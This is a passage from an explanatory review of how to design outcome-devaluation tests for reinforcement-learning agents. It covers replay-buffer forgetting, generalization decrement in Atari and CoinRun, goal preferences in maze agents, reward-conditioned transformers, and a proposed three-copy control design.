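The predicted reward at T1 stays above 2, the reward at T2, as long as more than a third of the stored visits are old. An agent that acts on this prediction keeps choosing T1 because it has not fully learned that T1 lost value. An experimenter might conclude that the agent has formed a habit or come to pursue T1 for its own sake, even though it is choosing the exit with the higher predicted reward.

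When Wan and colleagues cleared the buffer, the agents learned that T1 now gave a reward of 1, but their reward predictions for everywhere else became completely wrong. New experience came only from the T1 zone, and training on it overwrote what the network had learned about other places. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting can lower responding even if the test looks exactly like training. If unfamiliar inputs cause the drop in responding, returning the agent to its familiar environment should restore its behaviour, but if the devaluation phase has damaged the network, the agent will still perform badly there, as DreamerV2 and PlaNet did. Revealing this damage would require a sham devaluation, in which a comparison agent spends just as long in the T1 zone with T1 still worth 4.

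Wan and colleagues could look for the problem in both the agents' behaviour and their predictions for each part of the environment. The predictions showed whether an agent had failed to learn the new reward at T1 or had forgotten the reward at T2.

The type of network also matters. Wan and colleagues built a simpler planner whose inputs share few features, so learning about one place changes its predictions for few others. It adapted almost perfectly in Phase 2. A similar planner that used neural networks did not, even with its best settings, and if its Phase 2 training continued for long enough, it completely forgot the reward at T2. Extending the devaluation phase to make sure the agent learns the new value may therefore cause more forgetting.

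### What the first and third phases can rule out

LoCA classifies an agent, as adaptive or not, only if the agent comes close to the best possible reward in Phase 1. Otherwise, poor results in Phase 2 could mean that the agent never learned the task. Van Seijen and colleagues had already met this problem with PlaNet. They did not report a regret for it because it could not solve their hill-climbing task, where reaching an exit took 80 to 120 steps, far more than in the tasks it had handled before.

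The same requirement would help in a devaluation test with keys and chests, because an agent that rarely collected keys in training has little room to collect fewer after devaluation. But good performance in Phase 1 does not show that the agent still has its abilities after the devaluation phase.

An agent may also fail in Phase 2 because it can't do well with the new rewards whatever experience it gets, or because its learning has slowed so much that it can't adapt to any change. Both explanations are unlikely if the agent performs well after training across the whole environment in Phase 3.

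PlaNet and DreamerV2 recovered in Phase 3 when Wan and colleagues had cleared their buffers, reaching more than 80% of the best possible average reward with suitable settings. When the agents kept their old data, they did not reach this level with any tested setting, and DreamerV2 stayed with the lower-reward target even after a much longer Phase 3. Because agents with old data struggled even when they could experience both targets again, their failure in Phase 2 is not specifically a failure to plan with new information.

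Recovery in Phase 3 does not rule out damage in Phase 2 either, because Phase 3 gives the agent new experience of everything it may have forgotten. Good performance at the end shows only that the agent could relearn. The experimenter would have to check before retraining to find out whether the agent still had the necessary knowledge during the devaluation test.

### Keeping the rest of the model intact

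Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) addressed old data and forgetting together in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When an ordinary replay buffer is full, it discards its oldest experience, wherever that experience came from. Their buffer discards old experience only from places near the agent's current location. During Phase 2, data from new visits to T1 replaces data from old ones, while data from T2 remains.

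At the start of training, a separate network learns from random exploration which places are close together. It gives similar codes to situations one action apart and different codes to situations farther apart. The researchers then freeze this network, so it does not change when a reward changes.

With an ordinary large buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 after the true reward had dropped to 1, which matches the formula above if half the stored visits are old. With a small buffer, the agent predicted about 1 at T1 but forgot the reward at T2. With the new buffer, predictions were accurate at both T1 and T2, and DreamerV2 and PlaNet performed nearly optimally in Phase 2.

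Results from a simple grid world show that the timing of a test can also determine whether an agent is judged adaptive. Two agents with large ordinary buffers nearly reached the best performance early in Phase 2, then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new visits to T1 to correct its estimated reward and enough old experience to preserve the rest of what they had learned. As the old experience disappeared, the agents lost their ability to find T2.

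Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the world model instead. Their agent grouped places by reward and consistently found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. In one version, a shared network had a separate reward predictor for each group. When the agent detected an unexpected reward at T1, it cleared the old data for that group, updated the T1 predictor and kept the rest of the world model fixed.

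Agents with divided models adapted faster than those with the local-forgetting buffer. They also did well in two harder versions of LoCA, one with randomly varying rewards and another that also made the T1 zone slippery in Phase 2. The slippery zone changes the context at the same time as the value. Separating their effects would require a comparison agent that experiences the slippery zone while the reward at T1 is still 4.

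These results show that deep networks can respond to a lower reward by changing their choices throughout an environment. They also make an ordinary agent's failure harder to interpret. DreamerV2 failed with one buffer and succeeded with another, so its persistence at T1 depended partly on how it stored old experience, not only on whether it could plan. However, the successful tests were fairly easy. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that reaching a target with the arm took about 25 actions on average, and that longer tasks might need better planning as well as better memory.

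### Changing an agent's goal image

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) call their experiment in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* outcome devaluation. A simulated robot in a T-shaped maze learned to leave through the left exit for a reward of 1,000 instead of the right exit for 500. Its network combined a habitual tendency, based only on what the robot had seen, with a goal-directed one that also used an image of the place it was trying to reach. The more certain tendency had more influence on the robot's movements.

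To devalue the left exit, Han and colleagues switched the goal image to one from the right exit, then examined the first two trials. They ran the test 50 times for each amount of training. Robots with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted towards the right exit. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the shift was smaller and habit had more influence. Long training has a similar effect in rats.

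But the new goal image also showed the robot where to go, so the experiment tests how strongly a habit persists when the goal changes more than whether the robot can work out the consequences of a lost reward.

The switch also makes the effects of value and context difficult to separate. The experimenters changed the left exit's value by changing the goal image, which is also part of the robot's input during the test, so a comparison robot could not receive the new image while keeping its old goal. The robot may also have persisted after long training because its predictions about reaching the right exit had become less accurate, as it learned from recent experience, which increasingly consisted of trips to the left.

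In a related experiment, Han and colleagues set the left exit's reward to zero and let the robots keep learning. Robots that had trained longer beforehand took longer to switch to the right exit. The researchers attribute part of this delay to the goal-directed system, which also needed time to adjust. Habit therefore explained only part of the slow change after long training, even though the network had a built-in habitual tendency.

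### Newer world-model agents

More recently, Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, changed the effect of lava in a maze. When harmless lava became harmful, Dreamer, a world-model agent, adapted fully, and faster than an agent without a world model. But it never found the shortcut that opened when harmful lava became safe. An agent that has learned to avoid something may not go near it often enough to discover that it has changed.

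These agents kept learning in the altered maze, so their behaviour does not show what they could infer before experiencing the changes. The changes also affected more than value, because harmful lava took a point from the agent and ended the episode. The results still suggest a practical difference between lowering and raising an outcome's value, since an agent that regularly visits an outcome will soon encounter any drop in its value.

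DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, has helped robots adjust to physical changes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), the agent needed about 40,000 more training steps to move from a simulated car to a real one, and about 10,000 to adjust to a single change in how the real car handled. The researchers suggest studying changes to the reward in future work.

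*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a method that is almost the reverse of devaluation. After initial training, the robot updates only the part of its DreamerV3 model that predicts how its actions change the world. The part that predicts reward stays frozen, so the robot can adapt without a reward signal. If an experimenter lowered a reward during this stage, the robot would keep predicting the old one, so its persistence in seeking that reward would be no more informative than a fully frozen agent's.

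## Experiments that alter the situation and leave value unchanged

Researchers have also run the reverse experiment, in which they train an agent, freeze it, and change something about its task while leaving the reward as it was. Any fall in responding is then the generalization decrement, R(train, high) − R(test, high). Most of these studies report game scores, which only partly reflect how often an agent performs a particular action, but they show how much behaviour can change when no outcome has lost value.

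### One filled-in line

In the Atari game Amidar, a player moves along the lines of a grid and earns reward the first time they cross each line segment. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate the value of each move from the screen, then made small changes to the board. In one example, they filled in one segment before play began, as if the player had already crossed it. This brought the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward.

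The agent did worst when the researchers filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and games often ended before it had crossed a single segment.

An altered board might simply be harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each altered version. An agent trained with some segments already filled earned 77% of the baseline reward, and one trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so both versions were playable. But an agent trained with one to four enemies removed earned only 14%, so unfamiliarity may not be the main reason for a low score in that version.

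The original network also overestimated how much reward the agent would earn in the altered games. In the ordinary game, its errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. The agent's inactivity therefore did not come from an accurate prediction that little reward was available.

Witty and colleagues then compared the activity in the network's last layer during training and testing. The further this activity was from anything in training, the worse the agent did. This measure of unfamiliarity is based on the network's own activity, so it can be large even when the board looks almost unchanged to a person.

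Training the agent until its reward stopped rising made it slightly worse at handling altered boards. In rats, long training tends to make lever pressing less sensitive to devaluation. If long training also makes a network more easily disrupted by changes in the situation, its responding could fall further in a devaluation test for reasons unrelated to value. An experimenter could then mistake the drop for an effect of devaluation and miss a habit.

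### Small changes to many games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, altered a wider range of Atari games by overwriting parts of each game's memory as it ran. They trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. Like Witty and colleagues, they also trained agents on the altered versions. These are some of their average scores:

| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, altered game | Agent trained on altered game | Random play, altered game |
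|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

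In altered Pong, the original agent scored 7.5 points more than random play, about a fifth of the 38.2-point advantage of the agent trained on that version. The corresponding figure was 14% in Boxing, 15% in Ms. Pac-Man, 36% in Space Invaders and 75% in Freeway.

In Pong, agents learn to judge where the ball is from the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball. When the opponent stands still, its paddle no longer gives the right information about the ball's position, even though the change looks as if it should make the game easier.

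Kangaroo's zero may have a different cause. The player can score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or reaching her joey. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents in this game tend to fight enemies instead of rescuing the joey. Removing the monkeys may therefore have removed the agent's main source of points without disrupting its policy. Similarly, an agent in a maze with fewer keys will collect fewer keys even if it goes after every one it sees.

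Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested six types of deep-learning agent on up to 17 games with about 30 changes in total, and all six did worse overall. For PPO agents, changing the colours in River Raid cut the score from 16,186 to 368. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, turning the paddle and ball red cut the score from 391 to 4. Turning all the blocks red did not reduce the score, which was 413.

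The same change could also affect agents in opposite ways. In Star Gunner, when some flying enemies stood still instead of moving, the score of DQN, an agent that learns the value of each action, rose from about 59,000 to 235,000, while PPO's fell from about 29,000 to 4,000. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right lowered both scores, but DQN's fell much more (from 4,173 to 475) than PPO's (from 1,406 to 1,158).

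Delfosse and colleagues (2025) also tested 128 people, each on one of 15 games, to check that the altered games were not harder. After some practice on the original game, people scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15. The exceptions were Ms. Pac-Man, in which the maze changed, and Bank Heist, in which police cars constantly chased the player.

Agents given information about objects instead of raw pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. To reduce the decrement, an experimenter could therefore start by changing the form of the input, though this would not protect against changes in gameplay.

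Delfosse and colleagues (2025) also corrected for points that an agent could earn by chance:

change = [(M_altered − C_altered) − (M_original − C_original)] / |M_original − C_original|

M is the agent's score and C is the score from random play. Suppose an agent picks up 100 keys in the training mazes and 40 in an altered maze, while random movement picks up 20 in the training mazes and 30 in the altered one. The raw count falls by 60%, but the corrected change is (10 − 80)/80, or −88%. The agent has lost most of its skill at finding keys, and the raw count understates this loss because keys are easier to run into by accident in the altered maze.

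In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many Atari games to let researchers edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games performed worse under most changes, including some that only replaced the images of objects. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare. Their system can also turn a bonus into a penalty, which would lower a frozen agent's score even if its moves stayed the same.

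### Agents that stay competent

A change in the environment doesn't always disrupt an agent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play the running game CoinRun on many generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but often skipped the coin.

In these levels, a general loss of skill can't explain why the agents missed the coin. The coin hadn't lost value either, since it still gave the full reward of 10. The agents had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. If an experimenter had devalued the coin before this test and counted how often the agents collected it, the low count would have looked like a devaluation effect.

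The agents did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it were invisible, and the agents collected it more often than that. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test.

The researchers' key-and-chest agents also kept their skills in an altered maze. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the ratio was reversed in the test mazes. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward.

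The scarcity of keys in training is a simpler explanation for this behaviour than that the agents had come to pursue keys for their own sake. Picking up every key was always sensible in training, so the agents had no reason to learn when to stop. Under either explanation, an agent tested in a maze with surplus keys would collect many of them even after the chests were devalued. The surplus could also hide a fall in key collecting caused by the chests' lower value.

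Langosco and colleagues give a formal way to distinguish competent pursuit of the wrong goal from aimless behaviour. They calculate the probability of the recorded behaviour τ under two explanations:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum covers the goals R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second covers fixed policies d that pursue no goal. The weights η express how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the altered situation and the first probability is higher, it counts as competently pursuing the wrong goal.

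Suppose an agent takes ten moves straight to an empty corner, with four possible moves at each step. The probability that a random policy would take this path is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. For an agent that is heading for that corner and makes the right move 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If there are 100 equally plausible goals, the 0.35 drops to 0.0035, which still favours the goal-directed explanation by about 3,700 to 1. But the result depends on which fixed policies the experimenter includes, because a memorised sequence of ten moves would produce the same path every time.

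The CoinRun and key-and-chest results show that unfamiliar surroundings do not always disrupt a network's behaviour. One likely reason is that these agents had trained on many different levels, while Witty and colleagues' agent had started every game from the same position on the same board. Langosco and colleagues note that without varied training, agents tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. However, the coin's position did not vary during training, so the CoinRun agents kept their skills but did not reliably pursue the coin.

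### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most detailed study of what agents pursue in unfamiliar situations. Its agents moved through small, randomly generated mazes, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Each earlier step gave a reward of −0.1, and the episode otherwise ended after 200 steps.

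Brown and Young used 12 training objects, which combined three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each object, then made eight copies of each agent and trained one copy further on each of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis included 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Some of the 96 were trained on the same object in both stages.

To test the agents, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each pair in 100 mazes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

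The agents could have behaved erratically, since their training had never required them to choose between two rewarding objects. To check whether their choices were consistent, Brown and Young used a method from chess ratings. Every object gets a score V for each agent, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Under this formula, an agent that prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds should prefer crosses to diamonds by an even larger margin. The researchers estimated each agent's scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Excluding near ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

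An agent with consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects has not simply lost its abilities, but its preferences may differ from those its trainers intended. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that colour mattered more to agents trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An experimenter who changes how a chest looks therefore can't assume which features the agent will respond to.

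### Counting the episodes that end with nothing

Brown and Young's third outcome, reaching neither object, helps to separate a general decline in behaviour from a change of preference. In their model of these choices, each object has a value v, and reaching neither has a value of zero:

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

Suppose object A has value 2 and object B has value 0. The table shows what happens if both values fall by 2 or if only A's does.

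| Case | Reaches A | Reaches B | Reaches neither | A's share when the agent reaches an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 79% | 11% | 11% | 88% |
| Both values fall by 2 | 47% | 6% | 47% | 88% |
| Only A's value falls by 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

As with visits to a single exit in LoCA, the experimenter can't distinguish the two cases from A's count alone. An experimenter who drops the unfinished episodes and records only A's share would notice the change of preference but miss the general decline. Counting all three outcomes separates the cases, because the agent reaches both objects less often in a general decline but reaches B more often if only A has lost value.

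In the third outcome, the agent may reach neither object because it wants neither or because it can't find its way, and the model treats these as the same. If the agent fails to reach even the object from its last stage of training, which appears in 23 of the pairs, it has probably lost some of its ability to move through the maze. Random wandering can also look like a lack of preference, because the agent can easily run into one of the two objects within 200 steps.

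### Earlier goals that persist

Brown and Young also found that later training did not erase earlier preferences. One agent, trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, came to pursue crosses but still strongly preferred blue or diamond-shaped objects to most others. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared agents whose training histories differed only in one feature of the first object.

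If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature in the second stage. After training on red diamonds and then red crosses, an agent valued red even more but had only a weak preference for crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking.

Brown and Young explain this with a simplified model in which an object's value depends on the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the object's value to a fixed level, about 1.4 in their fitted model. In the simplest version, colour and shape are equally easy to learn and start at zero, so training on red diamonds gives red and diamonds 0.7 each. A red cross therefore starts the second stage at 0.7, and training adds only 0.7 more, half to each feature. Red ends at 1.05 and crosses at 0.35. If the first object had been a blue diamond, crosses would have ended at 0.7.

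In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The model uses 57 fitted parameters to predict every agent's choices from its training history. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a model that gives each outcome the same probability. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. Leaving out the order of the stages raised the error only slightly, to 0.153.

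These agents never experienced a fall in the value of an outcome, but the persistence of old goals matters for devaluation tests because a devaluation phase is further training. If that training takes place among red chests, it may also change the agent's response to red keys but leave its response to blue chests largely unchanged. The agent's behaviour in the test could then depend on which features the two phases shared as well as on what it learned about the outcome.

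Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They also trained only one agent for each training history, so differences between individual agents may partly reflect chance. The broader patterns are more reliable because they come from averages over many agents.

### Rewards as part of the input

Agents that receive rewards as input can also respond to a changed reward signal because it is unfamiliar. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network that learns to predict actions in recorded episodes. Along with the observations, it receives the total reward that each episode went on to earn from that point. In a test, the experimenter replaces this number with a target, which is the total reward the agent should earn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the target then goes down by the amount of each reward the agent receives:

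target at next step = current target − reward received

Withholding a reward changes this input. Suppose an agent starts each episode with a target of 10 points and usually earned nearly all of them in training, so the target was close to zero by the end. If chests stop giving points, the target stays at 10, and late in the episode the agent receives a number it rarely or never received at that stage in training.

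The change is larger for a related agent called RvS, whose input is the average reward per remaining step needed to reach its target. In an episode of 200 steps, a target of 10 points gives an initial input of 10/200, or 0.05. The input stays at about 0.05 if rewards arrive at a steady rate, but if none arrive, it doubles to 0.1 by the halfway point and reaches 1, 20 times its usual value, with ten steps left.

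Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested RvS and the Decision Transformer on a simulated walking robot with unusually high target returns. When trained on a dataset of mostly poor performances, RvS did well with targets up to about the highest return in the data, but its performance dropped sharply beyond that. RvS handled high targets when trained on better datasets, and the Decision Transformer handled them on all three datasets.

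The researchers suspected that the Decision Transformer could ignore an unfamiliar target because it received the target and the observation as separate inputs. They built a version that joined the two inputs so that the network could not ignore the target. This version's performance followed the target closely and dropped quickly when the target was unfamiliar.

Other results suggest that the target has little effect on the Decision Transformer's actions. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) found that information about the target nearly vanishes inside the network, which leaves the agent's actions largely independent of the target. But *Decision Transformer* originally reported a strong correlation between the targets and the returns the agent achieved. In the Atari game Seaquest, a high target led the agent to score higher than any episode in its training data. The target's effect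 may therefore depend on the task and the data.

An agent that ignores its target return avoids this source of generalization decrement. But its behavior would also change little if an experimenter tried to devalue an outcome by changing the target.

High targets can hurt performance, even for Decision Transformers. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that in a set of control tasks, a target of twice the best possible return could give poor and sometimes catastrophic results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such results are hard to predict because training does not constrain what a policy does when its target is far above any return in the data.

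A missing reward can also change how a network represents its surroundings. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) set every reward in the input to zero for trained transformer agents in grids and branching mazes. The network's internal activity for the rewarded place sometimes differed more from its activity for other places when rewards were present. The experiment examined only internal activity, so the effect on the agents' choices is unclear.

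Agents that receive rewards can also learn from them during a test, so a change in their behaviour need not be a generalization decrement.

### Starting positions and time limits

Witty and colleagues' most damaging changes included a new starting position. The player could pass through each of these positions in a normal game, but only after crossing other segments, so the agent had never seen the player there on an empty board. The agent failed because the combination was unfamiliar, although each part was familiar. A maze in which an agent holds many keys but every chest is still shut could cause the same problem.

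Witty and colleagues also started the agent in situations possible in normal play but which it would not usually reach by itself. In some tests, it took over from a human player or another agent partway through a game. In others, it made 10 or 20 random moves before continuing. These changes shortened its games less than changes to the board did and left its value estimates more accurate.

Training with more varied starts made the agent more robust. An agent that had begun every training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward as the ordinary agent when it took over from human players. The gain was similar on altered boards.

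*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) searched for the starting states that most harmed the performance of agents trained to work with a partner. In some settings, these states reduced the reward to nearly zero. Agents that had trained with a more varied group of partners were less affected. Because the search targeted the worst cases, the results show how large a decrement can be, and a typical change of starting state should do less damage.

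A different time limit can change the results even if the agent behaves as before. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of reaching an object at each step in familiar mazes and a 1% chance in an altered maze. With a limit of 200 steps, it reaches the object in nearly 100% of familiar mazes and 87% of altered ones. With a limit of 50 steps, it reaches the object in 92% and 40%. The agent slows by the same amount in both tests, but its success rate falls much more under the shorter limit.

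An episode's step limit can also be part of the agent's input. RvS divides its target by the number of steps remaining, so with a target of 10, extending an episode from 200 steps to 1,000 lowers the initial input from 0.05 to 0.01. A recurrent agent may have a related problem in long episodes, because its memory can reach states that never occurred in training.

### Language models with altered context

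A language-model agent receives most of its situation as text, including its instructions and a record of what it has done so far. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested what happens when parts of this context disappear. On a fixed set of 80 tasks, the researchers deleted a random share of the context and compared the agent's average scores, where 1 is the best possible:

| Share deleted | Code | Office | Security | Web | Average |
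|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The average score rose by about 0.05 however much text the researchers deleted, but scores in some categories changed much more. With 10% deleted, the score fell by 0.14 on coding tasks and rose by 0.28 on security tasks. Some of this could be chance, since each category contains only part of the 80 tasks. Deletion also removes information, so its effect may be larger than that of rewording the text. Still, the tasks and their scoring stayed the same throughout. If an experimenter devalued an outcome by adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions, a change of 0.1 or 0.2 in one type of task would be weak evidence that value was the cause.

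Other researchers have changed only the rewards in a language model's context. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a model attempted a task repeatedly and was shown its earlier attempts with a reward for each. The researchers compared true rewards with flipped, random and missing ones. They flipped a reward by subtracting it from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards, so on a scale from 0 to 10 an 8 became a 2.

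The model did better with a record of earlier attempts than without one, but the improvement was largely the same whichever rewards the record showed. Strange or missing rewards therefore caused little generalization decrement. But the model made little use of the rewards to judge how good each attempt was, so if its behavior stayed the same after a reward fell, that would not be evidence of a habit.

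*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reached a different result with a similar method. When the researchers set every reward to zero, the model's best performance over repeated attempts was clearly worse. Losing the information in the true rewards may have caused this drop, or a long row of zeros may have disrupted the model in some other way. Flipping the rewards could help separate these explanations, because it keeps the usual range of numbers but reverses their meaning. If the model then did worse on the same task, it would be responding to what the numbers meant, and unfamiliar values alone could not explain the drop.

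## Building a fair comparison for an artificial agent

Researchers have used most of the necessary controls separately, and together they suggest how to run a devaluation test on the key-and-chest agent. The chests in the earlier example have to change, because Brown and Young's results suggest that an agent trained to avoid red chests might also avoid red keys. In the revised version, red keys open square chests and blue keys open round ones, and all the chests are the same brown.

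The experimenter could then proceed as follows:

1. Train ten networks from different random starting weights, and check that each collects most keys of both colours.
2. Make three copies of each network, called A, B and C.
3. Put every copy in rooms with chests, keys in hand and no keys on the floor. Square chests now cost copy A a point, and round chests cost copy B a point. Copy C still earns a point from every chest.
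4. Give the three copies the same number of episodes, steps and weight updates, then freeze them.
5. Check that copy A avoids square chests and copy B avoids round ones, both in the rooms and in the test mazes.
6. Test every copy in ordinary training mazes and in altered mazes where the chests stay shut, counting red and blue keys separately.
7. Compare the copies of each network with one another, then average the differences over the ten networks.

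The last step needs several networks because extra test episodes only measure one network more precisely.

### Why three copies

Copy C receives the sham devaluation, which repeats every step except the change in value. This isolates the effect of a long stay in rooms without keys. If copy C also collects fewer keys afterwards, it has probably forgotten part of the task, as DreamerV2 did when it trained in only one corner.

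The same number of updates can change the weights by very different amounts. Copy A predicts a point from a square chest and loses one instead, so its prediction is off by two points and the training algorithm makes large corrections. Copy C gets the point it predicts, so its weights may barely change. Large corrections can damage a network regardless of what they train it to do.

Copy B helps to control for this. Its predictions are also off by two points, but for round chests, so red keys still lead to something valuable. Suppose that out of 100 red keys, copy C picks up 90, copy B picks up 80 and copy A picks up 30. Copy A then picks up 60 fewer than copy C, with about 10 of those due to retraining in general and about 50 to the lower value of square chests. These figures are estimates, because copy B may use the time it saves on blue keys to collect more red ones.

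The copies' experiences also diverge during the devaluation phase. Copy A soon stops opening square chests, so it sees fewer open chests than copy C and its episodes last longer. If the training algorithm can learn from recorded experience, the experimenter can give all three copies the same recordings in the same order and change only the rewards. Algorithms such as PPO need fresh experience from the current policy, so the experimenter can match the number of steps and updates but not every observation.

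### Matching what the copies receive in the test

All three copies should play the same mazes from the same starting positions. They can also share the random numbers, between 0 and 1, that the program draws at each step to select a move according to the policy's probabilities. With shared draws, two copies that assign the same probabilities make the same move. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a maze experiment with language models. Paired runs were identical until one received an extra message, so any later difference resulted from that message.

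Sharing mazes and draws also saves testing time. Suppose the number of keys collected per maze has a standard deviation of 2 for each copy. With separate mazes, the variance of the difference between two copies is 4 + 4 = 8. If shared mazes and draws produce a correlation of 0.8 between the copies' key counts, the variance falls to 8 − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6, and 200 shared mazes estimate the average difference as precisely as 1,000 separate ones.

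A reward input is harder to match. If square chests send −1 to copy A during the test and +1 to copy C, the copies receive different inputs, and a network with memory can learn from them. The experimenter could send zero to every copy, but that is unfamiliar if rewards were common in training. The experimenter could instead count only the keys each copy picks up before it opens its first chest. No reward would have arrived by that point in training either, so the input is familiar and the same for all copies. An agent without a reward input or memory avoids the problem.

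Devaluation can change the length of an episode even in a training maze. A copy that refuses square chests plays until time runs out, so it has more time to find keys. The experimenter should count each copy's keys over the same steps, such as the first 100 and then the next 100. If all copies do well at first and get worse later, long episodes are a likely cause.

Finally, each copy's memory should start every test episode blank, as in training. An exception is an experiment that uses memory to devalue the outcome, by letting the agent open worthless chests just before the test, because erasing the memory would undo the devaluation. In that case, copies B and C should spend the same number of steps opening chests before the test and keep their memories too. Copy B is especially useful here because it has seen the same mixture of gains and losses as copy A.

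### Predicted results for four agents

The table shows invented results for four kinds of agent, as the number of keys collected out of 100. In each cell, the first number is for copy C, which had the sham treatment, and the second is for copy A, whose square chests lost their value. Both copies of every agent collect 90 blue keys in the training maze.

| Agent | Red keys, training maze | Red keys, altered maze | Blue keys, altered maze |
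|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to value | 90 / 30 | 90 / 30 | 90 / 90 |
| Insensitive to value, disrupted by the altered maze | 90 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Sensitive to value and disrupted | 90 / 30 | 50 / 17 | 50 / 50 |
| Sensitive to value, but devaluation does not carry over | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 90 |

An experimenter who tested only copy A in the altered maze would see the four agents go from 90 red keys in training to 30, 50, 17 and 90. The second agent's copies A and C both collect 50, so it isn't sensitive to value, but the result from copy A alone would make it look fairly sensitive.

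The sensitive agent and the agent that is both sensitive and disrupted give the same results in the training maze. They differ in the altered maze, where Copy C's count is 90 for the sensitive agent and 50 for the disrupted one. Devaluation reduces the disrupted agent's count by 60 red keys in the training maze and 33 in the altered maze, but this is about two thirds of the total in both.

The blue keys in the training maze are a check for damage. If copy A collected only 40 of them while copy C collected 90, damage would probably also explain part of the drop in the number of red keys copy A collected.

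The second and fourth agents are harder to tell apart. Their results differ only because the altered maze disrupts the second, and this disruption is unrelated to value. If the maze also disrupted the fourth, the two rows would be identical. An agent that is neither sensitive nor disrupted would also match the fourth row.

Checking whether copy A avoids square chests in the training maze can help, much as the consumption test does with rats. If it avoids them but keeps collecting red keys, the experimenter can repeat the devaluation in rooms more like the maze, still without keys on the floor. If copy A then collects fewer red keys, that suggests it is the fourth agent. If it doesn't, insensitivity becomes more likely, though the rooms may still not have been similar enough.

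### Familiarity and its cost

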